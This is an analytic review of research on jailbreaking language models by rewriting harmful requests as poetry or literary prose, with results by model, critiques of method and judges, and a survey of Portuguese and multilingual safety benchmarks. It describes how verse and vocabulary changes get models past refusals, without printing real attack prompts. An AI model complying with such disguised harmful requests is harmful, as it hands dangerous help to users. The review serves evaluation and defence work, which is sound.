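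More importantly, the 62% has no prose baseline. The 8.1% can't serve as one because the handwritten poems contain different requests from the AILuminate prompts. Success rates also ranged from 24% to 84% across poems, and all six poems about cyberattacks reached at least 68%. Models might have answered some of these requests in prose too.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a later study by members of the same group, suggests that this is possible. It compared hand-labelled answers to 20 pairs of poems and prose requests from the same four areas of risk. Qwen3-14B, which was not among the original 25 models, gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. Twenty pairs and one model are too few to settle the matter, but the result shows why the comparison is needed.

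### What changed besides the form

The machine-written verse does have a prose baseline, which makes it the stronger evidence. But it is hard to say what caused the 35-point gap.

Bisconti and colleagues say that verse was the only change and that it altered only the surface of each request. But the rewriting rules required imagery, metaphor or rhythm, so a prompt could meet them without a regular metre. Sorokoletova and colleagues later published the rewriting instruction for what appears to be the same set of poems. Under that instruction, the model had to disguise the request as well as put it into verse. A prose version with the same amount of disguise would have been a better control.

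The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average. They used different words and were probably less familiar to the models than the benchmark's direct requests. Any of these differences could have made refusal less likely. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of metre, figurative language, unusual vocabulary and narrative framing.

One model wrote all 1,200 poems, using five of the handwritten ones as examples of style. The result therefore applies to one kind of verse, and other poets or models might produce a larger or smaller effect. Because of the risk of misuse, the researchers published a harmless stand-in instead of the poems they tested. That precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether each poem scans or keeps the meaning of the original.

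Judging is a smaller problem. A panel of GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking labelled the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the models tested, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the verse. Five people labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between their labels and the panel's. The panel judged answers to both prose and verse, and it marked few of GPT-5's answers to verse as unsafe, so a general tendency to call answers unsafe doesn't explain the gap between prose and verse. The panel might still have been less accurate on answers that continued a poem's metaphor.

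The researchers call their rates a probable lower bound because they judged conservatively. But they also warn that model judges tend to mark too many answers as unsafe, which would raise the rates. Without separate error rates for prose and verse, the direction of any bias is uncertain.

The "safe" label also covers answers in which a model took a poem literally and wrote about its imagery. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may look safer because they fail to work out what a poem is asking for. The GPT-5 results fit this explanation, as the rate of unsafe answers to machine-written verse rose from 1.5% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the middle one and 6.1% for the largest. But the smaller GPT-OSS model did much worse than the larger one (23.3% against 8.9%), and Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-Max. Counting refusals and misreadings separately would test the explanation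 better than comparing models by size.

Neither part of the experiment included harmless poems, so the results can't show whether verse made a model worse at recognising harmful requests or just more likely to answer any request.

### Newer models and other styles

A literature search found no replication of the poetry result by another research group. The closest test on newer models comes from the original group and uses no verse. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on AILuminate requests that a model had rewritten in five literary or scholarly styles. The models gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of the direct requests and to between 36.8% and 64.7% of the rewritten ones, depending on the style.

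| Unsafe answers to rewritten requests | |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |

High failure rates evidently don't require metre or rhyme. But these rewritten requests also added a task, such as interpreting a text, and that task might have mattered more than the style. The judges were again among the models tested, and they were instructed to mark uncertain cases as unsafe.

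Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested in both experiments, gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the machine-written verse and 25.5% of these prose rewrites. The experiments used different prompts and judges, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a good result on verse can't replace testing other styles.

### Removing one poetic device at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to find out what it contributes. Sorokoletova and colleagues ran ablations on Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 46.9% of the machine-written poems and 10.4% of the prose prompts. They divided poetic style into vocabulary, sentence structure, rhyme, metre, stanza form, imagery and sound patterns such as alliteration. For each device or combination of devices, they used 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts. They removed the device from poems that had drawn an unsafe answer and added it to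 prose prompts that had not.

Removing rhyme moved 5 of 30 successful poems towards refusal, and adding it moved 7 of 30 refused prose prompts towards unsafe answers. These results are close to the average for all devices, which was about 16% in each direction.

Even these small effects may not come from rhyme. The researchers chose poems that had already succeeded and prose that had already failed, so each outcome could change in only one direction. If one rewording in six changed a model's response regardless of rhyme, we would expect five changes among 30 successful poems, which is what the experiment found. Rewording each poem while keeping its rhymes would have shown how often rewording alone changes the response.

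Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the seven prose prompts became successful because of new vocabulary, not rhyme. Making those prompts rhyme had meant replacing words that models often associate with harm. They then tested vocabulary directly by putting the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems and removing them from the prose. This changed the outcomes, while substituting fairly neutral terms did not.

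The paper's main text gives no separate figure for metre. In one example, the model still gave a harmful answer after the researchers removed several metrical features, so regular metre was not necessary in that case. Metre could still contribute elsewhere, or have an indirect effect by forcing a poet to replace a familiar word with one that fits the line. To separate these two possibilities, a test would have to change the rhythm but keep the important words.

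The researchers conclude that poems get past safeguards through the combined effect of many irregularities rather than any single device. The vocabulary result supports a simpler explanation, that the model fails to detect harm when the usual words for it are missing. Accumulated irregularity may also contribute, but the reported figures don't show how much.

In their second experiment, Sorokoletova and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. A simple classifier trained on these weights distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but similar classifiers predicted whether the answer would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy. The researchers infer that the model recognises poetic form but processes it largely separately from harm.

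That doesn't show that the model recognises metre. The classifier relied most on attention to punctuation and to function words such as *the* and *of*. Prompt length may also have helped it. The researchers averaged attention over tokens to control for length, but each token usually gets less attention in a longer prompt, because a fixed amount is divided among more tokens. Comparing metrical poems with unmetrical ones of the same length, layout and vocabulary would be a much better test.

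### The argument for testing verse in Portuguese

João Queiroz, a researcher at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Brazil, argues that the poetry results make tests in Portuguese necessary. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, proposes such tests but reports no experiment. The argument has five steps:

1. Models answer harmful requests more often in verse than in prose, at least in English and Italian.
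2. This happens because safeguards depend on surface patterns typical of instructional prose.
3. Nobody has measured the effect in Portuguese, which has about 260 million speakers.
4. Portuguese has flexible word forms and word order, and highly structured traditions of written, spoken and sung verse. These could make the effect stronger or weaker.
5. Tests in Portuguese should therefore specify scansion, metre and prosodic variation, and not treat poetry as a single condition.

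The first step is well supported only for English. The handwritten poems included Italian ones, but Bisconti and colleagues don't report separate results for them, and all the machine-written verse was in English. Separate Italian results would be useful because Italian is much closer to Portuguese than English is, in grammar and in how poets count syllables.

The second step is a hypothesis. The vocabulary result from Qwen3-14B fits it, since the model seems to have relied on familiar harmful words. Queiroz goes further and suggests that each metrical pattern should follow a distinct path through a model's internal representations, but no experiment has tested this.

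On the fourth step, Queiroz leaves the direction of the effect open in one passage but suggests in another that the weakness may be more pronounced in Portuguese. It could also be less pronounced. Portuguese verbs share endings, so *trocar* ("to change") rhymes with *trancar* ("to lock") and thousands of other infinitives, and flexible word order gives a poet more ways to fit a word into a line. A Portuguese poet may therefore be able to keep the original word for something harmful where an English poet would need a substitute. If the effect depends on vocabulary, richer inflection could make verse less effective at getting past safeguards.

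Whichever way the effect goes, a single rate for "poems" can't show whether line length, rhyme or word choice caused it. Queiroz makes the same criticism of the original experiment, and also faults it for withholding its poems and using models as both writers and judges. He says the study lacks results by model and by category of risk too, but its tables include both, though not results by style of verse.

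He suggests that experimental prose, with broken syntax and wandering associations, might get past safeguards even more easily than verse because it is harder for models to recognise. The nearest evidence is a test of five English prose styles by Galisai and colleagues. Stream of consciousness, the style closest to his description, had the lowest success rate, at 36.8%. Machine-written verse had a higher rate, 43.1%, but the two rates were measured on different models, so the comparison is only weak evidence against his suggestion.

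### How to count a Portuguese line

Scansion means dividing a line of verse into metrical syllables and marking its stresses. Unlike ordinary syllable counting, Portuguese scansion stops counting at the last stressed syllable and can merge vowels that meet between words into one syllable.

*Os Lusíadas*, Luís de Camões's sixteenth-century epic, opens with *As armas e os barões assinalados*, roughly "The arms and the distinguished men". The line has twelve syllables when every word is pronounced separately. The table shows two ways of scanning it, with the main stresses in bold.

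| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e os* merged | As | **ar** | mas | e os | ba | **rões** | as | si | na | **la** | – | dos |
| *e os* separate | As | **ar** | mas | e | os | ba | **rões** | as | si | na | **la** | dos |

If *e* ("and") and *os* ("the") merge, the line has ten metrical syllables, with its main stresses on the second, sixth and tenth. If they stay separate, it has eleven, and the last two main stresses move to the seventh and eleventh. Neither count includes the final *-dos*, because it comes after the last stress.

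Readers choose ten because the rest of the poem uses ten-syllable lines, but either count is possible without that context. Queiroz notes more generally that the same line may have nine or ten syllables depending on how a reader treats its vowels, and that neighbouring lines and convention help to decide. Two careful people can therefore label the same prompt differently without either making a mistake.

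Conventions for counting syllables also differ between languages. Italians normally count one syllable after the last stress, so they would say a line like this one has eleven syllables. A test that compares Italian and Portuguese verse should use the same counting method for both, or it will record a difference that doesn't exist.

Ordinary requests can also fit a traditional metre by accident. *Como troco a fechadura?* ("How do I change the lock?") has seven metrical syllables: *Co-mo-tro-co a-fe-cha-du*. The *-ra* isn't counted because it falls after the last stress, and the *-co* of *troco* merges with *a*. Seven syllables make a *redondilha maior*, one of the most common lines in Portuguese popular poetry. The question contains no metaphor or unusual word, so a request can be metrical without the other changes that accompanied metre in the English experiments. However, a single line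 doesn't establish a metre; readers usually notice one when the pattern recurs over several lines.

### What to record about each poem

*Versificação Adversarial em Português como Operador de Jailbreak em LLMs* (Queiroz, 2026), the Portuguese version of the paper, gives the traditional names for lines of seven to twelve syllables. It also names four variants of the ten-syllable line, which differ in where the main stresses fall.

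| Ten-syllable line | Usual main stresses |
|---|---|
| Heroic | 6 and 10 |
| Sapphic | 4, 8 and 10 |
| *Martelo* | 3, 6 and 10 |
| *Gaita galega* | 4, 7 and 10 |

The names overlap. A *martelo* line also has the stresses of a heroic line, so two people who hear the same rhythm could give it different names. Recording the stress positions avoids this disagreement.

The next table lists the variables that a test of Portuguese verse would need. Most follow from Queiroz's proposal.

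| Variable | What to record | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Line length | Number of metrical syllables | More than one count may be valid |
| Stress | Position of each main stress | Readers may disagree about weak stresses |
| Merging of vowels | Whether each pair of neighbouring vowels merges | Spelling usually doesn't show it |
| Rhyme | Which lines rhyme, and in which accent | A rhyme in Lisbon may fail in São Paulo |
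| Line breaks | Whether each break matches a pause in the sentence | Moving a break can also change the emphasis |
| Form | Cordel, repente, rap or another tradition | Each brings its own vocabulary and subjects |
| National variety | The writer's variety and the one used for scansion | They may differ |

Line breaks need particular care because a text model receives them as characters in the prompt. Enjambment, where a sentence runs past the end of a line, can put a verb on one line and its object on the next without changing a word. If a model responds differently to the same words written as prose, the layout is a more likely cause than the rhythm.

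Poetic forms differ in register and subject matter as well as metre. Cordel is narrative verse that poets from north-eastern Brazil traditionally sell in cheap booklets, often in six-line stanzas of seven-syllable lines. In repente, singers take turns improvising within strict patterns. Rap fits words to a beat, so the number of syllables can vary from line to line, and counting them misses much of the rhythm. If a model failed more often on cordel than on sonnets, metre would be only one possible reason.

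The national variety of Portuguese affects the syllable count as well as the words. Speakers in Portugal shorten or drop many unstressed vowels that most Brazilians pronounce. Brazilians often add a vowel between certain consonants, so *advogado* ("lawyer") can sound like *adivogado* and gain a syllable. Rhymes also differ, and *mãe* ("mother") rhymes with *também* ("also") in Lisbon but not in most Brazilian accents. The spelling of these words is the same in both countries, so a model can't infer from it which accent the poet had in mind.

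### Whether a text model has access to sound

Metre isn't directly present in a text model's input, because the model receives tokens rather than sound. Its tokeniser may split a word in the middle of a syllable, and the space between *e* and *os* doesn't show that a reader might merge them.

A model could still learn much about sound from text. Rhyming poems show which endings sound alike, and dictionaries and language courses describe pronunciation. Portuguese spelling helps more than English spelling because it nearly always shows where the stress falls. *Sabia* ("knew"), *sábia* ("wise woman") and *sabiá* (a songbird) differ in spelling only by their accents, and each is stressed on a different syllable. In English, the noun *record* and the verb *record* are spelled the same but stressed differently.

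A separate test could check whether a particular model has learned to scan by asking it to count metrical syllables and mark stresses in lines that experts have already scanned. The lines should be new, because a model could answer from memory if given a standard example from Portuguese lessons, such as the opening of *Os Lusíadas*. For some lines, the test should accept more than one reading.

A model that passes such a test may still ignore rhythm when it isn't asked to scan a line, so passing wouldn't show that metre affects refusal. Metre could also affect refusal in a model that fails, since writing in metre changes word order, word length and vocabulary, all of which a text model can detect. A difference between metrical and unmetrical prompts would be easier to attribute to sound if it appeared only in models that can scan, and if the wording were otherwise closely matched.

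### Accent and intonation in speech

Speech contains information that a written prompt lacks. Some voice assistants transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. The transcript may mark a question with a question mark, but it loses most of the speaker's rhythm and emphasis. Other models process the audio itself and could respond to how someone speaks as well as to the words.

In Portuguese, intonation can decide the grammatical mood of a sentence. *Troca a fechadura* can be a command, "Change the lock", or a statement, "She changes the lock", because the verb form is the same and the subject can be left out. With rising intonation, it can also be a question. Mood strongly affected refusals in the English tests by Klerings and colleagues, so a spoken test would need to record mood even when the words stay the same. If a system transcribes speech first, the model might receive the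 same text for the command and the statement.

If a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one accent, it could lose the word that made a request harmful. The language model might then answer a question that looks innocent, and a tester could mistake this for a failure to refuse. The recogniser could also garble the whole request, leading to an irrelevant reply. A tester who keeps the transcript can distinguish these errors from a change in the model's tendency to refuse. If a model processes audio directly, a tester could check its understanding by playing it a harmless sentence in the same voice and asking it to repeat the sentence.

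Researchers could test accent separately from intonation by having speakers from Portugal, Brazil and Angola record the same sentence with the same intended mood. They could test intonation by having one speaker record the sentence as a statement and as a question. Both Bisconti and colleagues and Galisai and colleagues tested only text, so their results can't show whether accent or intonation would affect how a model responds to a spoken request.

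## Which languages have safety tests, and what exists for Portuguese

An experiment on Portuguese verse or register needs the same requests in plain Portuguese for comparison. In English, collections like HarmBench already provide such requests. Recent reviews of safety tests in other languages show that coverage drops quickly after Chinese and the larger European languages.

### How far the research extends beyond English

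Yong, Ermis and colleagues found in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) that papers studying only English have outnumbered all other safety papers in every recent year. They searched Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024 for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". The search returned nearly 300 papers, 28% of which were unrelated to language model safety. Among the rest, the lead of English-only papers grew from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with roughly a tenth as many papers as English.

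Most other languages appear mainly in large multilingual comparisons, which leave little room to examine any one of them. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never state the language studied, whereas every paper on another language does.

The search terms probably miss some work outside English, since a paper on detecting insults or hate speech may not use the word "safety" in its abstract. Counting datasets instead of papers avoids part of this problem. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025 and found datasets in 111 languages. Chinese was the most common apart from English, with 22 mentions, followed by French with 19 and Italian with 18. Portuguese came tenth. Burmese and Tagalog each appeared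 once.

The table shows how many of the datasets include at least one language from each family. The examples in the last column are languages with a lot of inflection.

| Family | Share of datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 84.6% | Russian, Polish |
| Sino-Tibetan | 53.8% | None among the major languages; Chinese hardly inflects |
| Afro-Asiatic | 41.0% | Arabic |
| Niger-Congo | about 20% | Zulu, Swahili |
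| Turkic | under 11% | Turkish |
| Uralic | under 11% | Finnish, Hungarian |
| Dravidian | under 11% | Tamil, Telugu |

The published percentages are consistent with a total of 39 datasets, so "under 11%" means at most four. Some morphologically rich languages are well represented, with Arabic, Russian and Korean all among the ten most common. The shortage is in three families of largely agglutinative languages, which would be the most useful for testing whether long, many-part words weaken safeguards. Some newer tests include languages from these families, such as XL-SafetyBench, which has a Turkish part, and LinguaSafe, which has a Hungarian one.

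Krasnodębska and colleagues say they left out papers on a single language, although ten of the datasets they counted cover only one. Their review therefore probably undercounts single-language tests. They also treat Brazilian and European Portuguese as the same language, because many papers don't specify the variety.

### How the tests are made

A language can appear in many datasets and still have few prompts written by its speakers. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) examines where the text came from in 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general ability.

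| Origin of the text | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Written entirely by native speakers or taken from native sources | 8 |
| Translated entirely from English | 2 |
| Generated entirely by models | 2 |
| A mixture | 25 |

Only two benchmarks are fully translated, but most of the mixed ones also depend on translation. Mustafa and Wu call translation from English the dominant method. On their rating scale, MultiJail gets partial credit for native text even though it is a translated set.

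These ratings are fairly rough. The first author scored all 37 benchmarks, and the second independently rescored 12 of them. Their agreement was low on the use of native text (kappa 0.21) and equally low on dialect coverage. They then tightened the definitions and revised the scores. The broad pattern is probably right, but any single benchmark's rating could easily have been different.

Dialect and mixed language received the lowest average rating. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 cover only the standard written variety of each language. Dialect or mixed language is central to just three, two of them from Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil.

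Only five of the safety benchmarks systematically measure how often a system rejects harmless text. One of them tested filters that block any prompt a language model scores as statistically unusual, on the assumption that attacks are unusual text. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali. Such filters might also block prompts that contain rare inflected forms. If a test of morphology contained only harmful prompts, this general rejection of unfamiliar words could look like good protection.

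A benchmark that covers many languages can still hide a failure in one of them if it reports only an average. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with older models' scores on XSafety, where 100 means that every answer was harmless. Over ten languages, ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its lowest score was 62.6, in Bengali, while PaLM-2's lowest was 70.1. Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

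Guard models' scores can drop even more sharply from one language to another. Mustafa and Wu cite F1 scores from RabakBench, one of the Singaporean benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. WildGuard, which its makers evaluated only in English, scored 78.9% on Singlish and 2.3% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese. Tamil builds very long words and Chinese words hardly change, so a guard can fail almost completely with or without rich morphology.

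### Who runs the tests and who pays for them

Developers release models that support many more languages than they report testing for safety. In May 2025, Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Of the 24 models with a published technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Developers may do more testing than they report. Microsoft, for example, has an unreleased internal benchmark of multi-turn conversations that includes Portuguese.

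Government institutes also run tests, and their joint tests of AI agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, included prompts in Korean. More often, public bodies pay for the people and computers needed to test models in a national language. Portugal's recovery plan helped fund both of the main projects that test models in European Portuguese, and a programme of Brazil's science ministry supported the largest set of adversarial prompts in Portuguese. In Singapore, government investment in AI safety supported benchmarks that treat Singlish as a language in its own right.

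Cost explains much of the reliance on translation. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions. RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages, paid professionals between 19 and 54 US dollars an hour to adapt the prompts to each language. Machine translation costs almost nothing by comparison, but someone still has to check it for mistakes.

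### A test made for Polish

Polish, which has seven cases and marks person, number and often gender on its verbs, is a useful example of a richly inflected language with its own safety test. Krasnodębska, at NASK, a Polish national research institute, also led the work on PL-Guard, which has a balanced test set of 900 items and a noisy version for testing whether altered text makes a safety classifier less reliable. With 900 items, sampling error on an overall rate is at most about three percentage points either way, so the test can detect moderate differences between classifiers.

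But the noisy version doesn't test morphology. Changing the last letter of a Polish noun can produce a spelling mistake or a different case. *Kota* and *kotu*, for example, are both correct forms of *kot*, "cat". If a classifier did worse on text with altered letters, a researcher would have to separate the real words from the misspellings among the altered words before concluding anything about inflection.

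Mustafa and Wu give PL-Guard 7 points out of 18. It gets full marks for dealing with the shortage of Polish data, but none for dialect or for harms specific to Poland. So a test set made for one language can still have some of the weaknesses of a translated one.

Careful labelling may matter as much as the amount of data. In a shared task on hate speech, the best system scored higher in Bodo (F1 of 0.85) than in English (0.81), even though Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, has very little digital text. The organisers think this is partly because the people who labelled the Bodo texts agreed with each other much more often. Bad labelling could also make a language look harder than it is.

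### Portuguese in multilingual datasets

Krasnodębska and colleagues list eleven datasets that include Portuguese, three of which are not public. The sizes below are totals across all the languages in each dataset.

| Dataset | Total size | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | 29,000 | Whether guard models recognise harmful prompts and answers |
| RTP-LX | 38,000 | Toxic language, and whether models can detect it |
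| XTRUST | 23,590 | Several kinds of trustworthiness, including privacy and health |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | 425,000 | Whether models continue a text in a toxic way |
| (Ermis and colleagues, no dataset name) | over 63,000 | Reducing toxic output |
| HONEST | 3,360 | Hurtful stereotypes in completed sentences |
| Multilingual HolisticBias | 6,000,000 | Bias towards social groups |
| MultiTP | 97,520 | Moral dilemmas |

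Most of these datasets test for toxicity or bias. A model could avoid insults in Portuguese and still help someone commit fraud, so a good result on them is weak evidence that it refuses harmful requests.

PolyGuardPrompts comes closer, since its categories include violent crime, weapons and privacy. If its items are divided evenly among its 17 languages, about 1,700 are in Portuguese. But it tests guard models, which classify text, and the requests a chat model refuses may differ from those a guard flags. Another weakness is that 77% of PolyGuard's training data is machine-translated from English sources. Mustafa and Wu also found that PolyGuard applied the same harm categories to every language without checking whether they suited each culture.

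RTP-LX did much better in their ratings, tying with RabakBench for the top score of 14 out of 18. RTP-LX measures false alarms as well as missed harm. One small model, Gemma 2B, wrongly marked up to 40% of harmless completions as toxic. For a study of toxic language in Portuguese, RTP-LX is probably the best starting point among these datasets.

### A refusal test in European Portuguese

DoNotAnswer-PT tests refusal directly. Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026), in *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, present it as one of ten tests on a public leaderboard for European Portuguese. It contains 939 requests in 61 categories of harm, all from the English collection Do-Not-Answer. The researchers translated the requests with Google Translate and corrected the results by hand, checking that each one kept its meaning and was in European Portuguese. They note that the second check was necessary because Google's basic translation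 service offers only a generic "Portuguese", which comes out as Brazilian.

Llama 3.3 70B classifies each answer into one of six categories: a refusal, a challenge to the request's assumptions, a presentation of several points of view, a disclaimer, an "I don't know" reply, or compliance with the request. Only compliance counts as a failure.

| Model | Requests handled safely |
|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 91.8% |
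| Mistral 24B | 88.5% |
| Gervásio 70B | 86.0% |
| Llama 8B | 83.6% |
| Gervásio 8B | 83.6% |

Gervásio is a version of Llama that the Lisbon group trained further on European Portuguese. The paper notes that the training improved the model's knowledge of Portuguese culture, but doesn't mention that the 70B version also became less safe. It complied with 14.0% of the requests, compared with 8.2% for the original Llama. The difference is about 54 requests, far too large to be sampling error. The 8B versions of Gervásio and Llama had the same score.

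Part of the gap might come from the judge. A Llama model scoring another Llama may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and further training could have made Gervásio's style less like the judge's. The paper reports no human check of the verdicts.

The scoring also makes the percentages hard to interpret. A model passes if it says it doesn't know how to do something, even if it would have helped had it known. Some requests are not clearly harmful. One asks whether the model can provide professional psychiatric treatment, and another asks for a description of a brutal murder, which a crime novelist might want. There are no matching harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

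The leaderboard also doesn't give scores for the English originals, so it can't show whether any of these models is less safe in Portuguese than in English. Adding those scores would be fairly easy, because the same judge could score both versions of each request.

### The AMALIA safety tests

A second Portuguese project used machine-translated prompts to test its own model, AMALIA, an open model with 9 billion parameters that prioritizes European Portuguese. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) compares it with twelve other models on three sets of harmful prompts. The team translated SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts in English) and the harmful half of XSTest (200 prompts in English) with a system it had built to produce European Portuguese. The third set was an existing multilingual version of AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts in English.

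An attack counted as successful if the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B labelled the answer "unsafe" or "controversial". The table gives the attack success rates for six of the models.

| | AdvBench | SimpleSafetyTests | XSTest, harmful half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, final version | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 10.8% | 7.4% | 2.9% |
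| Gervásio-8B | 12.9% | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.4% | 19.4% | 13.4% |

AMALIA had the lowest rate of any model on AdvBench and XSTest. It beat Gemma 2 by about one answer on each test, if the Portuguese sets are as large as the English ones. The difference between these models and Mistral-7B is much more convincing.

The figures also seem to contain a calculation or copying error. Every model's rate on SimpleSafetyTests ends in .4, but 100 prompts with one answer each should give whole percentages. A constant error would not change the differences between models, but a rate of 0.4% shouldn't be taken literally.

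Using Qwen3Guard as the judge may favour AMALIA, because Simplício and colleagues also used it to select part of the model's safety training data. They kept examples in which Qwen3Guard had marked the prompt as unsafe or controversial and the reply as safe, so AMALIA was trained on the kinds of prompt that the judge flags. A different judge, or human speakers of Portuguese, would be a more independent check.

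XSTest was designed to find models that refuse too much, so about half of its prompts are harmless but superficially resemble harmful ones. Leaving those prompts out removed the only measure of over-refusal.

The training data also included a safety dataset tailored to Portuguese culture, but all three tests use requests originally written in English, so the results can't show whether that dataset helped with harms specific to that culture.

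Gervásio did slightly worse than Llama on all three sets, which is consistent with the 70B model's result on DoNotAnswer-PT. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that models adapted to one language are often safer than larger multilingual ones. The evidence for Portuguese is mixed. AMALIA is safer than EuroLLM, the model it was built from, but Gervásio is no safer than Llama and sometimes less safe. AMALIA's training included thousands of safety examples, which may matter more than the amount of Portuguese in the training data.

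### Attacks on minority groups in Brazil

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) introduces the largest Portuguese set, MiJaBench, which has a narrower subject. MiJaBench tests whether models protect some minority groups better than others when a user tries to get them to write hate speech. It has 17,980 prompts in Portuguese about nine groups and 25,981 in English about thirteen.

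The researchers, at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, started with a separate collection of hateful statements in each language rather than translating, arguing that an insult in one culture can mean nothing in another. A large model, Qwen3-235B, then rewrote the statements as adversarial prompts, giving each a setting and one of four kinds of jailbreak framing. The Portuguese prompts were therefore not translations, but the statements they came from were synthetic, so the set doesn't show how Brazilians write hateful statements.

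Fourteen models answered the prompts, and three large models judged the answers by majority vote. Of the three Portuguese projects, only this one checked its judges against human labels. The majority vote matched the human labels on 89.6% of a Portuguese sample (kappa 0.73) and 91.3% of an English one (kappa 0.81).

The next table shows how many percentage points the share of refused attacks was above or below the average for each language, for the groups in both sets.

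| Target of the attack | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The groups rank similarly in the two languages, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Black people had the most protection in both and people with disabilities the least, but the gap was 20 points in English and only 9 in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues think that safety training, which is mainly in English, has taught models the priorities of American public debate, and that models apply them less strongly in Portuguese.

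That would fit the evidence, but so would simpler explanations. If models refused few of the Portuguese attacks, whichever group was targeted, refusal rates could not differ much between groups. The two collections of hateful statements also differ in content and in how people labelled them, as the researchers acknowledge. Errors by the judges also matter more in Portuguese, because several groups are within about a point of the average.

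The researchers describe the attacks on different groups as identical, but each group has its own 2,000 or so hateful statements. A group may look less protected because the statements about it are subtler and so harder to detect. Changing only the group's name in each prompt would rule this out, at least for statements that make sense about more than one group.

The type of jailbreak had a larger effect than the target. In English, models refused about 39% of the attacks under the least effective framing and 7% under the most effective. This benchmark has no harmless prompts either.

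### Two claims about Portuguese

Portuguese already had several safety evaluations when the English version of Queiroz's paper appeared in late 2025. HONEST had included the language in its test of hurtful stereotypes by 2021, and XTRUST, PolygloToxicityPrompts, RTP-LX and PolyGuard also covered it. Queiroz, who argues for tests of Portuguese verse, presents the language as lacking safety evaluations. That is wrong as a general claim, though nothing described here contradicts it if he means only evaluations that use verse.

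Silva and colleagues claim more narrowly that, to their knowledge, no benchmark in European or Brazilian Portuguese tested a model's safeguards before theirs, DoNotAnswer-PT. PolyGuard is only a partial counterexample, because it tests separate guard models rather than whether a chat model refuses. XTRUST evaluates the model itself but covers much besides refusal. The AMALIA team also found a multilingual AdvBench that included Portuguese, but it is unclear whether it came before DoNotAnswer-PT.

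The claim is therefore too broad. DoNotAnswer-PT may well be the first public refusal test made specifically for European Portuguese with every translation corrected by hand. That is still useful, because MultiJail contains serious mistranslations.

Safety tests for Portuguese can easily go unnoticed. The only benchmark devoted to Portuguese in Mustafa and Wu's corpus, PoETa v2, tests general ability, so someone relying on that review alone could reasonably conclude that nobody had made a safety test for the language.

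### What Portuguese tests still lack

The three projects that test chat models in Portuguese have complementary strengths, but none would be enough for a study of grammar or register.

| | DoNotAnswer-PT | AMALIA's tests | MiJaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | European | European | Brazilian |
| Origin of the prompts | English, corrected by hand | English, machine-translated | Generated in Portuguese |
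| Range of harms | Broad | Broad | Hate speech |
| Judge | One model | One guard model | Three models, checked against people |
| Harmless prompts | None | None | None |
| Register or verse as a variable | No | No | No |

All three leave out African Portuguese. Portuguese is an official language in Angola and Mozambique, where speakers use local vocabulary and often mix Portuguese with Bantu languages. A scam that uses a Mozambican mobile-payment service may look quite different from one designed for Lisbon or São Paulo, even if the verbs are the same.

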